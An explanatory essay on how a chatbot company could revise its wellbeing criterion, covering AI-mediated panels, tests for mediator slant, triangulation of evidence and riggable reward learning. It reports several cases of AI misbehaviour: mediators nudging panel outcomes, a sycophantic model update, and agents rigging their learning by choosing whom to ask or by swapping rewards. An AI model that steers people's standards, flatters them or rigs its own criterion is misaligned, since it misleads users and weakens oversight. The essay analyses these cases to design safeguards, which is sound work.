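The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the members never talk to each other. It produces a paragraph of text, so the company would still need members to rate its fixed cases to get a weight on validation.

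### Preferred statements and changed minds

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with people, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine wrote longer statements, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still agreed more with its statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

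The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. But their ratings didn't differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised people's opinions, or on whether they included the minority's view. Those two qualities matter more than clarity to a company that wants an accurate record of dissent.

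Taking part also changed people's opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and agreement did not change. So something about the mediation, beyond learning what others thought, brought people together. This effect may not be specific to AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when groups preferred the human mediator's statement.

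The machine gave minority opinions at least as much weight, on average, as the minority's share of the group. Where groups disagreed, the minority made up an average of 29 per cent of members, and the researchers estimated that its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But the majority gained members in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and the minority in only 20 to 26 per cent. On a panel of 70 AI users and 30 other people, the 30 might see their view well represented in the final text and still lose some of their members to the majority.

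Finally, the team ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. Different groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion on several of them moved in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Good arguments may have persuaded people in every group, or the AI mediator may have been biased in the same direction each time.

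Tessler, Bakker and colleagues looked for such a lean and found that groups whose statements leaned further towards "agree" did not move significantly further in that direction. This is reassuring, but the test compares groups with one another, so it could easily miss a lean that was similar in all of them. It also scores each text only on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", and a mediator can influence people through the reasons it emphasises without taking either side.

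### More people, and people who are not there

Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest a way to include many more people. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the results. The ten people at each table could check their own statement more easily than one that draws on 1,000 opinions. The researchers also warn that seeking endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements, and nobody has yet shown that the layered version works.

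*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) goes further and lets AI agents deliberate for absent people. On its public website, an agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written memory. It can then join debates by itself, write an opinion in the user's name, propose group statements and rank other agents' statements. The user can correct any of this later.

The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 within a debate (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have been unusual. But opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747). Low and colleagues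 think this suggests that language models generally tend to fall back on their own default views.

Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. When someone did revise an opinion, the platform couldn't determine whether the agent had misrepresented them or they had changed their mind. A company looking for shifts in people's standards most needs to make this distinction.

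Such agents are a poor fit for a wellbeing panel. Nina's agent would argue for the standard she told it about, mixed with the underlying model's defaults, and she wouldn't be there to hear the bus driver's reply. The method also works badly for choosing a number. When Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using language models as judges, the statements that agents recognised as their own tended to be vague, and agents recognised the most specific ones less often. "Both friendship and feeling heard matter" would probably win more support than "validation should have a weight of 0.35".

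### Five ways a mediator can influence the verdict

The company convenes a panel because AI may have changed how its users judge their lives. An AI mediator can influence the whole panel in the same way at once, including the bus driver, who is there partly because he has never used a chatbot.

An AI mediator could most obviously influence the panel through its summaries. Suppose Nina writes that she would rather talk to something that listens than to a friend who interrupts, and the driver writes that a woman who never sees her friends is lonely, whatever she says. The mediator could report that members value feeling heard and that some also mentioned friends. That summary would contain nothing false, but it would omit the driver's point that Nina's own verdict may be wrong.

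Summaries can also affect the numbers people choose. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. In the larger of the two studies, each group held three discussions in random order, one with no facilitator and one with each of two AI facilitators. The AI did not significantly increase agreement, but it changed where the money went. One women's charity received 3.8 percentage points less when the AI mainly summarised, and 5.5 points less when it stepped in to fix problems such as hasty agreement. Judging by the transcripts, the AI often repeated and formalised unusual proposals, which turned one person's suggestion into a reference point for everyone.

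The researchers had not planned this analysis and looked at nine charities, so some gaps would appear by chance. But these two gaps were highly significant, so chance is unlikely to explain them. If a panel member casually suggests 0.60 and the mediator repeats it in its next three summaries, other members may start to adjust from 0.60 instead of thinking about the lives they are rating.

The mediator's wording can introduce a slant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when language models from several families draft or improve texts on contested topics, they systematically push those texts in a particular direction. Its mathematical model and simulations show that such a slant can grow as it spreads through a social network. An AI that offers to polish members' opinions would therefore alter the evidence before the discussion starts. An AI can also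 outtalk people. In the smaller of Parisi and colleagues' studies, GPT-5 mini wrote about 580 words per discussion, while the three humans wrote about 100 in total.

A third route is the model that predicts which statements each member will endorse. If it predicts poorly from the bus driver's short, blunt opinion, the machine may discard the drafts he would have liked. Members can't correct this by ranking, because they see only the drafts that remain. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that such models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and that people over 65 were under-represented in the Habermas Machine's training data. Most of the people who still don't use AI are old, so the predictions could be worst for the members whose judgement the company most needs.

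The choice of evidence matters too. The Habermas Machine does not check or supply facts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that an AI could act as an expert on call, or coach members individually before they meet. They warn that one-to-one coaching builds rapport, which risks manipulation. A patient AI that helps Nina put her feelings into words would closely resemble the chatbot whose influence the panel is meant to check.

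Finally, someone has to decide when the discussion ends. The Habermas Machine stops after one round of critiques. If it had stopped before that round, the minority's weight in the text would have been 0.29 instead of 0.36. A mediator that could end the discussion whenever it predicted enough support might do so before the driver had objected, so the company should fix the number of rounds in advance.

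### When facilitation improves decisions

AI facilitation can help a group reach a better answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so they had to pool what they knew. In two thirds of the groups, an AI that did not know which candidate was best summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when agreement seemed to come too quickly.

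Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 52 of 92 (56.5 per cent) with it. The result was the same whether the AI addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately. Groups with the AI also sent roughly 60 per cent more messages agreeing with a choice.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from a similar task with 1,475 people in 281 groups. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final decision. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so it is unclear why only one found a benefit.

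In the hiring task, the researchers could see that the extra agreement came with more correct answers. The weight on validation has no correct answer to check against. If an AI-mediated panel agrees more readily on 0.50, its members may have pooled their reasons well, or they may have followed the mediator.

Panel members can't be relied on to notice how an AI facilitator affects their discussion. Participants in Parisi and colleagues' larger study preferred having one, and many said it made sure everyone was heard, but speaking time was shared no more equally than without it. People also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the AI had shifted how the money was allocated.

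### Whether a panel should aim for agreement

Several critics think the Habermas Machine has the wrong goal. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can be good for deliberation but worries about an artificial generator of consensus. Zaghouani (2026) summarises the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*: Habermas thought people must be open to agreement for a real exchange of reasons to take place, but he never held that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

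Palomo Hernández develops this objection in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*. People who are open to agreement will listen and may change their minds, but their discussion can still properly end in irreconcilable positions. A discussion run by the Habermas Machine cannot end that way, because the machine is designed to return a statement that people will endorse. Participants also only write and rank in private, so they never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. The company put Nina in a room with the bus driver partly so that they would have to do that.

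He also objects that a language model generated the discussion questions from examples its designers had written, and that the designers then removed any they thought might provoke offensive comments. But he grants that this step isn't really part of the machine, which could work equally well on questions that members choose.

The designers reply that common ground can include a shared account of a disagreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say a mediator could write that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which could inform a later vote or negotiation. They describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can criticise, revise or reject. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had already suggested that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, even if they don't share every view in it.

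An AI mediator doesn't have to manufacture consensus, since a language model can describe a dispute. But the Habermas Machine selects statements by predicted endorsement, and a frank account of a dispute may score lower than a vaguer statement that offends nobody. The chatbot company could avoid this by asking the mediator for two statements, one for members who want a high weight on validation and one for members who want a low weight. Each side would rank only the drafts of its own view. The company doesn't need a single statement that everyone likes, because it can calculate a weight from members' private ratings.

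Zaghouani suggests keeping endorsement as one part of the score and subtracting points when a draft leaves out an important criticism. This seems sensible but is untested, and somebody would still have to decide which criticisms are important.

### Testing the mediator before the panel meets

The company can test a mediator in rehearsals with people who will not sit on the real panel. It randomly assigns them to groups of five with no mediator, a trained human mediator, or one of two AI mediators built on different models. All the groups get the same briefing, question and time limit. Everyone privately rates the fixed cases before and after the discussion, and the company calculates each group's average weight on validation.

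Comparison groups without a mediator show how far people move just by talking, and those with a human mediator show what ordinary mediation does, provided the mediators don't use AI to prepare. Testing two AI models is better than testing one, because any difference between their groups must come from the mediators. But if both models move people equally, they may share a slant, as the agents in Low and colleagues' study seemed to.

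Suppose there are 100 groups of each type, and the change in a group's average weight has a standard deviation of 0.10 across groups. All the figures are invented.

| Mediator | Weight before | Weight after | Change | Difference from human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Human | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.01 | |
| AI model A | 0.42 | 0.49 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| AI model B | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

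The group is the unit of analysis here, because people who have talked to each other no longer give independent answers. The standard error of the difference between two types of group is

√(0.10² / 100 + 0.10² / 100) ≈ 0.014

so the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.028. Model A moved groups between 0.052 and 0.108 further towards validation than human mediators did. For model B, the interval runs from −0.018 to 0.038.

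Before the rehearsals, the company should decide how large a difference it can tolerate, say 0.05 in either direction. Model A fails because its interval lies entirely outside that range, while model B's lies inside it and passes this test. With only 40 groups of each type, the margin of error would be 0.044, giving intervals of 0.036 to 0.124 for model A and −0.034 to 0.054 for model B. Both intervals include 0.05, so the company could not tell whether either model's difference was tolerable. It should treat an unsettled result as a reason not to use the mediator, since otherwise a small test would be the easiest to pass.

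The full test needs 2,000 people, far more than the panel itself, so it makes sense only if the company plans to use the mediator many times.

Model A's failure doesn't prove that its groups reached a worse answer, because the model may have brought out a good argument that human mediators missed. The company can check by reading the transcripts, adding any such argument to everyone's briefing and running the rehearsal again. If the human-mediated groups then move as far as model A's, the argument probably explains the gap. If the gap remains, something else about the mediator is moving people.

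An average can also hide influence. Suppose that half the people in the rehearsals use AI. Compared with the human-mediated groups, model B could have moved non-users up by 0.09 and users down by 0.07, which averages to the +0.01 in the table. It would be erasing the difference between users and non-users that the company wants the panel to record. The company should therefore apply its limit to each group separately, which will require more participants.

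A quicker test needs no panel members. The company writes five opinions, three for a high weight on validation and two for a low one, and asks the mediator for a group statement. It then does the same with a mirror-image set, matched for length and quality, in which three opinions are for a low weight and two for a high one. Raters who don't know which set is which judge how far each statement favours its majority. If the statements consistently favour the majority more when it wants a high weight on validation, the mediator has a slant. This test should come first because it can rule out a bad mediator in an afternoon.

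### Letting members check how they were summarised

Ratings can stay the same while the written record misrepresents people, so members need to check the record themselves. Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it. To test a link, the system writes the statement again without that contribution and checks whether the clause changes. Members could challenge any clause that misstates their view. Nobody has yet tested the whole scheme with real groups.

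The company should ask every member directly whether the summary gives their view and their reason for it. It shouldn't count silence as approval, because few of Low and colleagues' users ever corrected their agents. Asking only whether people felt heard isn't enough, because they can feel included even when participation hasn't become more equal. Independent readers should also compare a random sample of summaries with what members wrote.

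These answers can disqualify a mediator even if it passes the test on weights. If 5 per cent of AI users say the mediator misstated their view but 20 per cent of non-users do, it is failing the people whose dissent is hardest to replace. The company should also reject a mediator that shows a clear slant on the mirror-image opinions, or whose effect on the weight could plausibly exceed the limit. It should publish all these rules before the first rehearsal.

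A pass applies only to the model version, instructions and question that the company tested. The facilitation experiments by Córdova, Parisi, Alsobay and their colleagues all used models that are now more than a year old. Newer models may summarise more faithfully, but they may also be more persuasive, and a supplier's update could change the mediator between panels. The company should keep using the version it tested and repeat the rehearsals before switching. If no AI mediator passes, the company can hire human mediators.

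## Combining reference points and deciding on an update

The support chatbot's criterion is due for a refit. It gives validation a weight of 0.20, but users' latest ratings of the fixed cases imply 0.60. The company has collected its reference points, and they conflict. (The figures are invented, and most come from earlier examples.)

| Source | Weight on validation | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
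| Current users, who supply the proposal | 0.60 | Too high if the chatbot has pushed them |
| Archive from before the launch | 0.20 | Too low if opinion has soundly changed since |
| Customers still waiting for the chatbot | 0.28 | Too high if users' views have reached them second-hand |
| Users after structured reflection | 0.50 | Too high if they reason carefully from an induced standard |
| Mixed citizens' panel | 0.35 | Too high if most members share the same AI influence |
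| Health index | No alarm | Misses any change in standards that leaves health alone |

The five weights average 0.39. But four of them would err upwards for the same reason, and adding another group of exposed raters could raise the average further. The company needs to combine the sources in a way that accounts for their likely errors.

### Stating the errors before seeing the results

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they can't run a trial and every other method has some bias. In *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) recommend comparing approaches whose main biases are largely unrelated. They ask researchers to state the direction of each bias where possible, and ideally to include approaches that err in opposite directions.

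*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (Treur, Lukas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of whether breastfeeding improves children's cognitive development. In the United Kingdom, better-off mothers are more likely to breastfeed, so wealth could explain a link. In Brazil, mothers of lower socio-economic position are more likely to breastfeed, so a benefit found in both countries is hard to attribute to wealth.

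The archive and the panel are a similar pair, because the archive's estimate is probably too low and the panel's too high. If both gave 0.35, neither error could easily explain the agreement. Agreement between the panel and current users would be weaker evidence, since the same AI influence could have raised both estimates.

Treur and colleagues also advise writing down the expected results in advance. The company might predict that the waiting customers should still be near 0.20 if only the chatbot has changed people's minds, but should have moved about as far as the users if opinion has changed generally. The actual figure of 0.28 is much closer to the first prediction.

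This method is better suited to estimating how far the chatbot has moved people, which has a true answer, than to choosing the weight. Lawlor and colleagues require every approach to address the same question, but the archive records what people used to think and the panel records what people think after hearing evidence. Both could be accurate and still differ. The company should therefore estimate the chatbot's influence first, then treat any remaining disagreement as one about values.

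### Whether the sources could be wrong together

Suppose the panel and the reflection exercise each have a one in five chance of wrongly backing the users. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 4 per cent of the time. If the same AI influence misleads both, that figure could rise as high as 20 per cent, at which point the second source adds nothing.

For each pair of sources, the company should ask what single cause could mislead both. Lawlor and colleagues do not count several statistical methods applied to one dataset as triangulation, because the methods share the dataset's measurement errors. If the company fits three models to its users' ratings and gets 0.60 each time, it still has only one piece of evidence. The commentary *Triangulation in biomedical research* also warns that methods can agree because of a fault in the data they share. Such a fault is less obvious in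 the company's weights, which all come from the same fixed cases, so one misleading description could distort them all. A second set of cases by different writers would help to reveal the distortion.

Waiting for every source to agree would be too strict. If four independent sources each wrongly object to a sound change 10 per cent of the time, at least one will object to 34 per cent of sound changes. A single objection should usually postpone an update rather than rule it out.

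Ignoring a lone objection is also risky. Some expert testers were uneasy about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, but OpenAI released it because test users liked it. The company later committed to blocking launches based on such qualitative signals, even when user metrics look good.

### Accept, limit, postpone or reject

The company can accept the proposed weight, move only part of the way to it, wait for a particular piece of evidence before deciding, or reject the proposal.

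| Pattern | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Users, waiting customers and the panel have all moved about equally far from the archive | Opinion has changed for reasons other than the chatbot | Accept |
| Users and the archive disagree, and an informed panel sides with the users | Users have good reasons, or the panel shares their AI influence | Limit if non-users on the panel moved after hearing the reasons; postpone if the result depends on the share of users |
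| Only the users have moved | The chatbot has changed their standard | Reject, and find out how the chatbot did it |
| After reflection, users and non-users meet in between | Part learning, part influence | Limit the change to the meeting point |
| Users report better lives but their health index has fallen | Unclear | Postpone and investigate |

In this round, the panel supports some increase. Suppose it chose 0.35 regardless of what share of its members use AI. Only current users support 0.60, and they lower that to 0.50 after reflection. The company therefore limits the change. If its rules cap each change at 0.10, the new weight is 0.30.

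Before adopting a weight, the company should check which behaviours it would start to reward. The flattering reply considered earlier adds 2 points of validation and loses 1 point of other goods, so any weight on validation above one third would reward it, including the panel's 0.35. The panel may never have intended to approve flattery, so the company should show the panel this consequence before going further.

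While a decision is postponed, the old weight keeps shaping what the chatbot does, so every postponement needs an end date and a statement of what evidence is missing. A rejection also needs some follow-up, because if the company leaves the chatbot's behaviour as it is, the same proposal will probably return at the next refit with more support.

OpenAI made decisions of this kind after its public survey on model behaviour. Its reviewers also considered risks that the survey could not show, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. That seems sensible, but it lets a company overrule the public on grounds the public never considered. Publishing the reasons for each decision would make that power harder to abuse.

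### Whether the AI can steer the result

Suppose the company initially thinks 0.20 and 0.60 are equally likely to be the right weight, so the expected result is 0.40. It lets the chatbot choose whom to invite to the panel, and the chatbot can find a panel that picks 0.60 nine times out of ten. The expected result is now 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call such a process *riggable*. Learning is *unriggable* if, at every stage, the expected criterion is the same whatever the AI does from then on:

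E[criterion | policy π] = E[criterion | policy π′], for any two policies π and π′

In an unriggable process, evidence can still change the criterion, but the AI has no policy (a rule for choosing actions) that would push the average result in a direction it prefers.

Ordinary relearning from a chatbot's users is riggable, even if the chatbot isn't trying to rig it, because the result depends on the chatbot's behaviour. In the formula for unanchored relearning, the weight settles at 0.70 if the chatbot overshoots its criterion by 0.1, and at 0.30 if it doesn't.

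Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the dangers with a child who asks a parent which career to want. Banking would bring the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, each by its own standard. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child chooses a standard by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother took away 1 point by either standard, the child would still ask her, because 9 is more than 1, even though this choice is worse by both standards.

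They also ran a simulated version in which the agent walks to a parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither and went straight to the money. It expected a reward of 4.9 because, without an answer, it still counted both careers as equally likely. Its reward by the correct standard was −0.1. A chatbot that decided when to hold panels could gain in the same way by postponing a panel that was likely to choose 0.20.

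### Learning that only discovers facts

An unriggable process can still go wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent is normally rewarded if it wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because, whether or not the agent swaps, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win and a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a black win. The agent will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

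Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the criterion depends only on facts about the world that the AI can discover but not change. The child's learning is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the chess example shows that an unriggable process may be influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an AI must maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the message itself. That message gives it no information if it must instead maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on. The company uses the waiting customers to estimate what people would say without the AI's influence, though second-hand influence can still affect their answers. The archive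 dates from before the launch, so the AI could not have influenced it.

A criterion can be unriggable and uninfluenceable and still be wrong. An archive from 1955 would be uninfluenceable, but it would contain the prejudices of its time. Both properties also conflict directly with relearning. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, though they leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable". The designers of an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance, whereas relearning is meant to let people change their minds later.

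### Acting only where every standard agrees

While the company argues about the weight, the chatbot still has to answer people. Carroll and colleagues' cautious rule could apply in the meantime. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every reachable standard θ

EU_θ is the total value that a person holding standard θ would expect from the policy. A standard is reachable if some behaviour by the AI could lead the person to hold it.

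Suppose users could come to hold any weight from 0.20 to 0.60. The score changes linearly with the weight, so the company only needs to check the scores at 0.20 and 0.60.

| Reply | Change in validation | Change in other goods | Value at 0.20 | Value at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | +2 | −1 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Frank | −2 | +1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Frank, then help with arranging a dinner | −1 | +2 | +1.4 | +0.2 |

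The flattering and frank replies both fail, so the only option left is silence. More generally, the chatbot could lower someone's validation by one point only if it raised their other goods by at least 1.5 points. It could lower their other goods by one point only if it raised their validation by at least 4 points. If it could lead people to any weight from 0 to 1, it could never trade one for the other. The rule allows a more persuasive chatbot to do less because such a chatbot can lead people to more standards.

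The dinner example passes because the rule applies to a policy's whole course, so later help can make up for a painful reply. But Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend inaction often in real situations. If only inaction passes, Carroll and colleagues think that could be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

Doing nothing can also be harmful. Kanwal and Tran note that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's path already includes something like addiction or violence. If a user describes a violent partner, the chatbot shouldn't stay silent just because she could later adopt a standard by which its advice was unwelcome. The rule works better as a temporary limit on replies that could change how people judge their lives than as a rule for everything the chatbot does.

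### What anchoring buys and what it costs

The company could anchor every refit to an old standard. The formula for drift assumed that users would put a weight of 0.30 on validation without any AI influence, so take 0.30 as the recorded standard here. If *a* is the share of each refit that comes from this record, then

criterion = *a* × 0.30 + (1 − *a*) × users' weight

users' weight = (1 − *s*) × uninfluenced standard + *s* × (criterion + *b*)

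As before, *s* is the share of their standard that users take from the chatbot, and *b* is the chatbot's overshoot. The table shows where the weights settle in two situations, both with *s* = 0.8. In the first, the uninfluenced standard is still 0.30 and the chatbot overshoots by 0.1. In the second, the chatbot doesn't overshoot, but people have found good reasons to value validation more, which has raised their uninfluenced standard to 0.50.

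| Share from the old record | Drift: users | Drift: criterion | Sound change: users | Sound change: criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A quarter | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Half | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| All | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

When the chatbot pushes users, a half share keeps them at about 0.43 instead of 0.70. It also makes the process much less riggable, because the overshoot moves the criterion by 0.07 instead of 0.40.

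But if people have changed their minds for good reasons, the same anchor leaves them at about 0.37 and the criterion at about 0.33. The anchor was meant to protect people from AI influence, but here it pulls them below the view they would hold without that influence, because they take most of their standard from a chatbot that follows the old record.

Whether this is worth the price depends on how likely drift is. With these numbers, and if errors in either direction matter equally, an anchor of any size reduces users' expected error when the chance of drift is above one in three. Below one in three, every anchor makes it worse. (If both things are happening at once, a half share leaves users at exactly 0.50, but only by luck.)

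Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study the cost in a model of a whole population with personal AI assistants. Each assistant keeps a running picture of its user's past values and pulls the user towards it with strength α. The picture updates at rate λ, and the user learns from their surroundings at rate *w*. If the values that best fit those surroundings change at a steady speed *v*, the user lags behind by

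(α + λ) / (λ*w*) × *v*

At the paper's default settings (α and λ both 0.1, *w* 0.05), users are 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the total error of user and assistant rises with α, the strength of that pull, so any fixed pull adds error. In simulations of a sudden, extreme change, a strongly influenced population stayed stuck with poorly fitting values. Its members kept using their assistants heavily because person and assistant still agreed.

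The model includes nothing like the chatbot's overshoot. Its assistants pull people only towards their own past, which can delay good changes, but the model contains no bad changes for the pull to prevent. The result is good reason to think that anchoring has a downside, but the company can't use it to judge whether that downside is too large.

Tomašev and colleagues propose an adaptive anchor, which weakens when people's values fit their surroundings badly and recovers once those values have caught up. This worked in simulation, although users slipped back unless the assistant's picture of them also updated faster. The researchers warn that rapid adjustments could make the system oscillate. The bigger difficulty for the company is that setting the anchor's strength requires knowing how far people are from the best values, which is what the company is trying to find out. A workable substitute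 is to move the recorded standard whenever the waiting customers' standard moves. In the second situation, both would move to 0.50.

### Safeguards and their faults

A limit on the change in each round gives the company time to notice a mistake, but it doesn't stop drift. With a maximum step of 0.10, the criterion can go from 0.20 to 0.60 in four refits. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose two limits on how far a system may shift people's preferences from where they would be under a baseline policy. One limits the gap at any moment, and the other limits the sum of the gaps over time, so even a small shift reaches the second limit if it lasts long enough.

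The company could similarly cap its criterion at 0.15 above the waiting customers' weight, currently a maximum of 0.43. But this kind of limit blocks good changes as well as bad ones, and someone has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system the right comparison may be a human tutor rather than no intervention.

A permanent group of people without the chatbot would show slow changes that a one-year wait would miss. If individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.25 (an invented figure), the company needs about 190 people in each group to measure a gap to within 0.05. If a fifth of the unexposed group start using a chatbot each year, the company must start with about 590 to have 190 left after five years, and those who remain will be less and less typical. If the chatbot does help people through a bad time, the company would also be withholding that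 help for years. It could let people start using the chatbot after a year and recruit others to replace them, but then it would miss any effect that takes longer than a year to appear.

Reversing an update requires complete records: every past criterion, the raw ratings behind it, the exact wording of the cases, the chatbot version and the reasons for each decision. Restoring an old criterion is quick, since OpenAI needed only about a day to restore its previous model, but it doesn't immediately restore people's standards. If users have settled at 0.70 and the company fixes the criterion at 0.30 again, then under the drift formula they return to 0.38 by the next round. But they return only because the chatbot is now influencing them in the other direction, and people who were happy with 0.70 might switch to a rival.

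The chatbot should have no say in when a refit happens, which cases raters see, who sits on the panel or whether an update goes ahead, because each of these choices could be used to steer the result. The company shouldn't have the only say either, since it profits when users return. An outside board with its own budget and direct access to the raw ratings could decide whether to approve updates. But its members will probably use AI too, and may ask a chatbot to summarise the evidence. The more discretion they have, the more an AI could gain by persuading them. Fixing the decision rules before each round limits that discretion, but the board will still need some for patterns that nobody foresaw.
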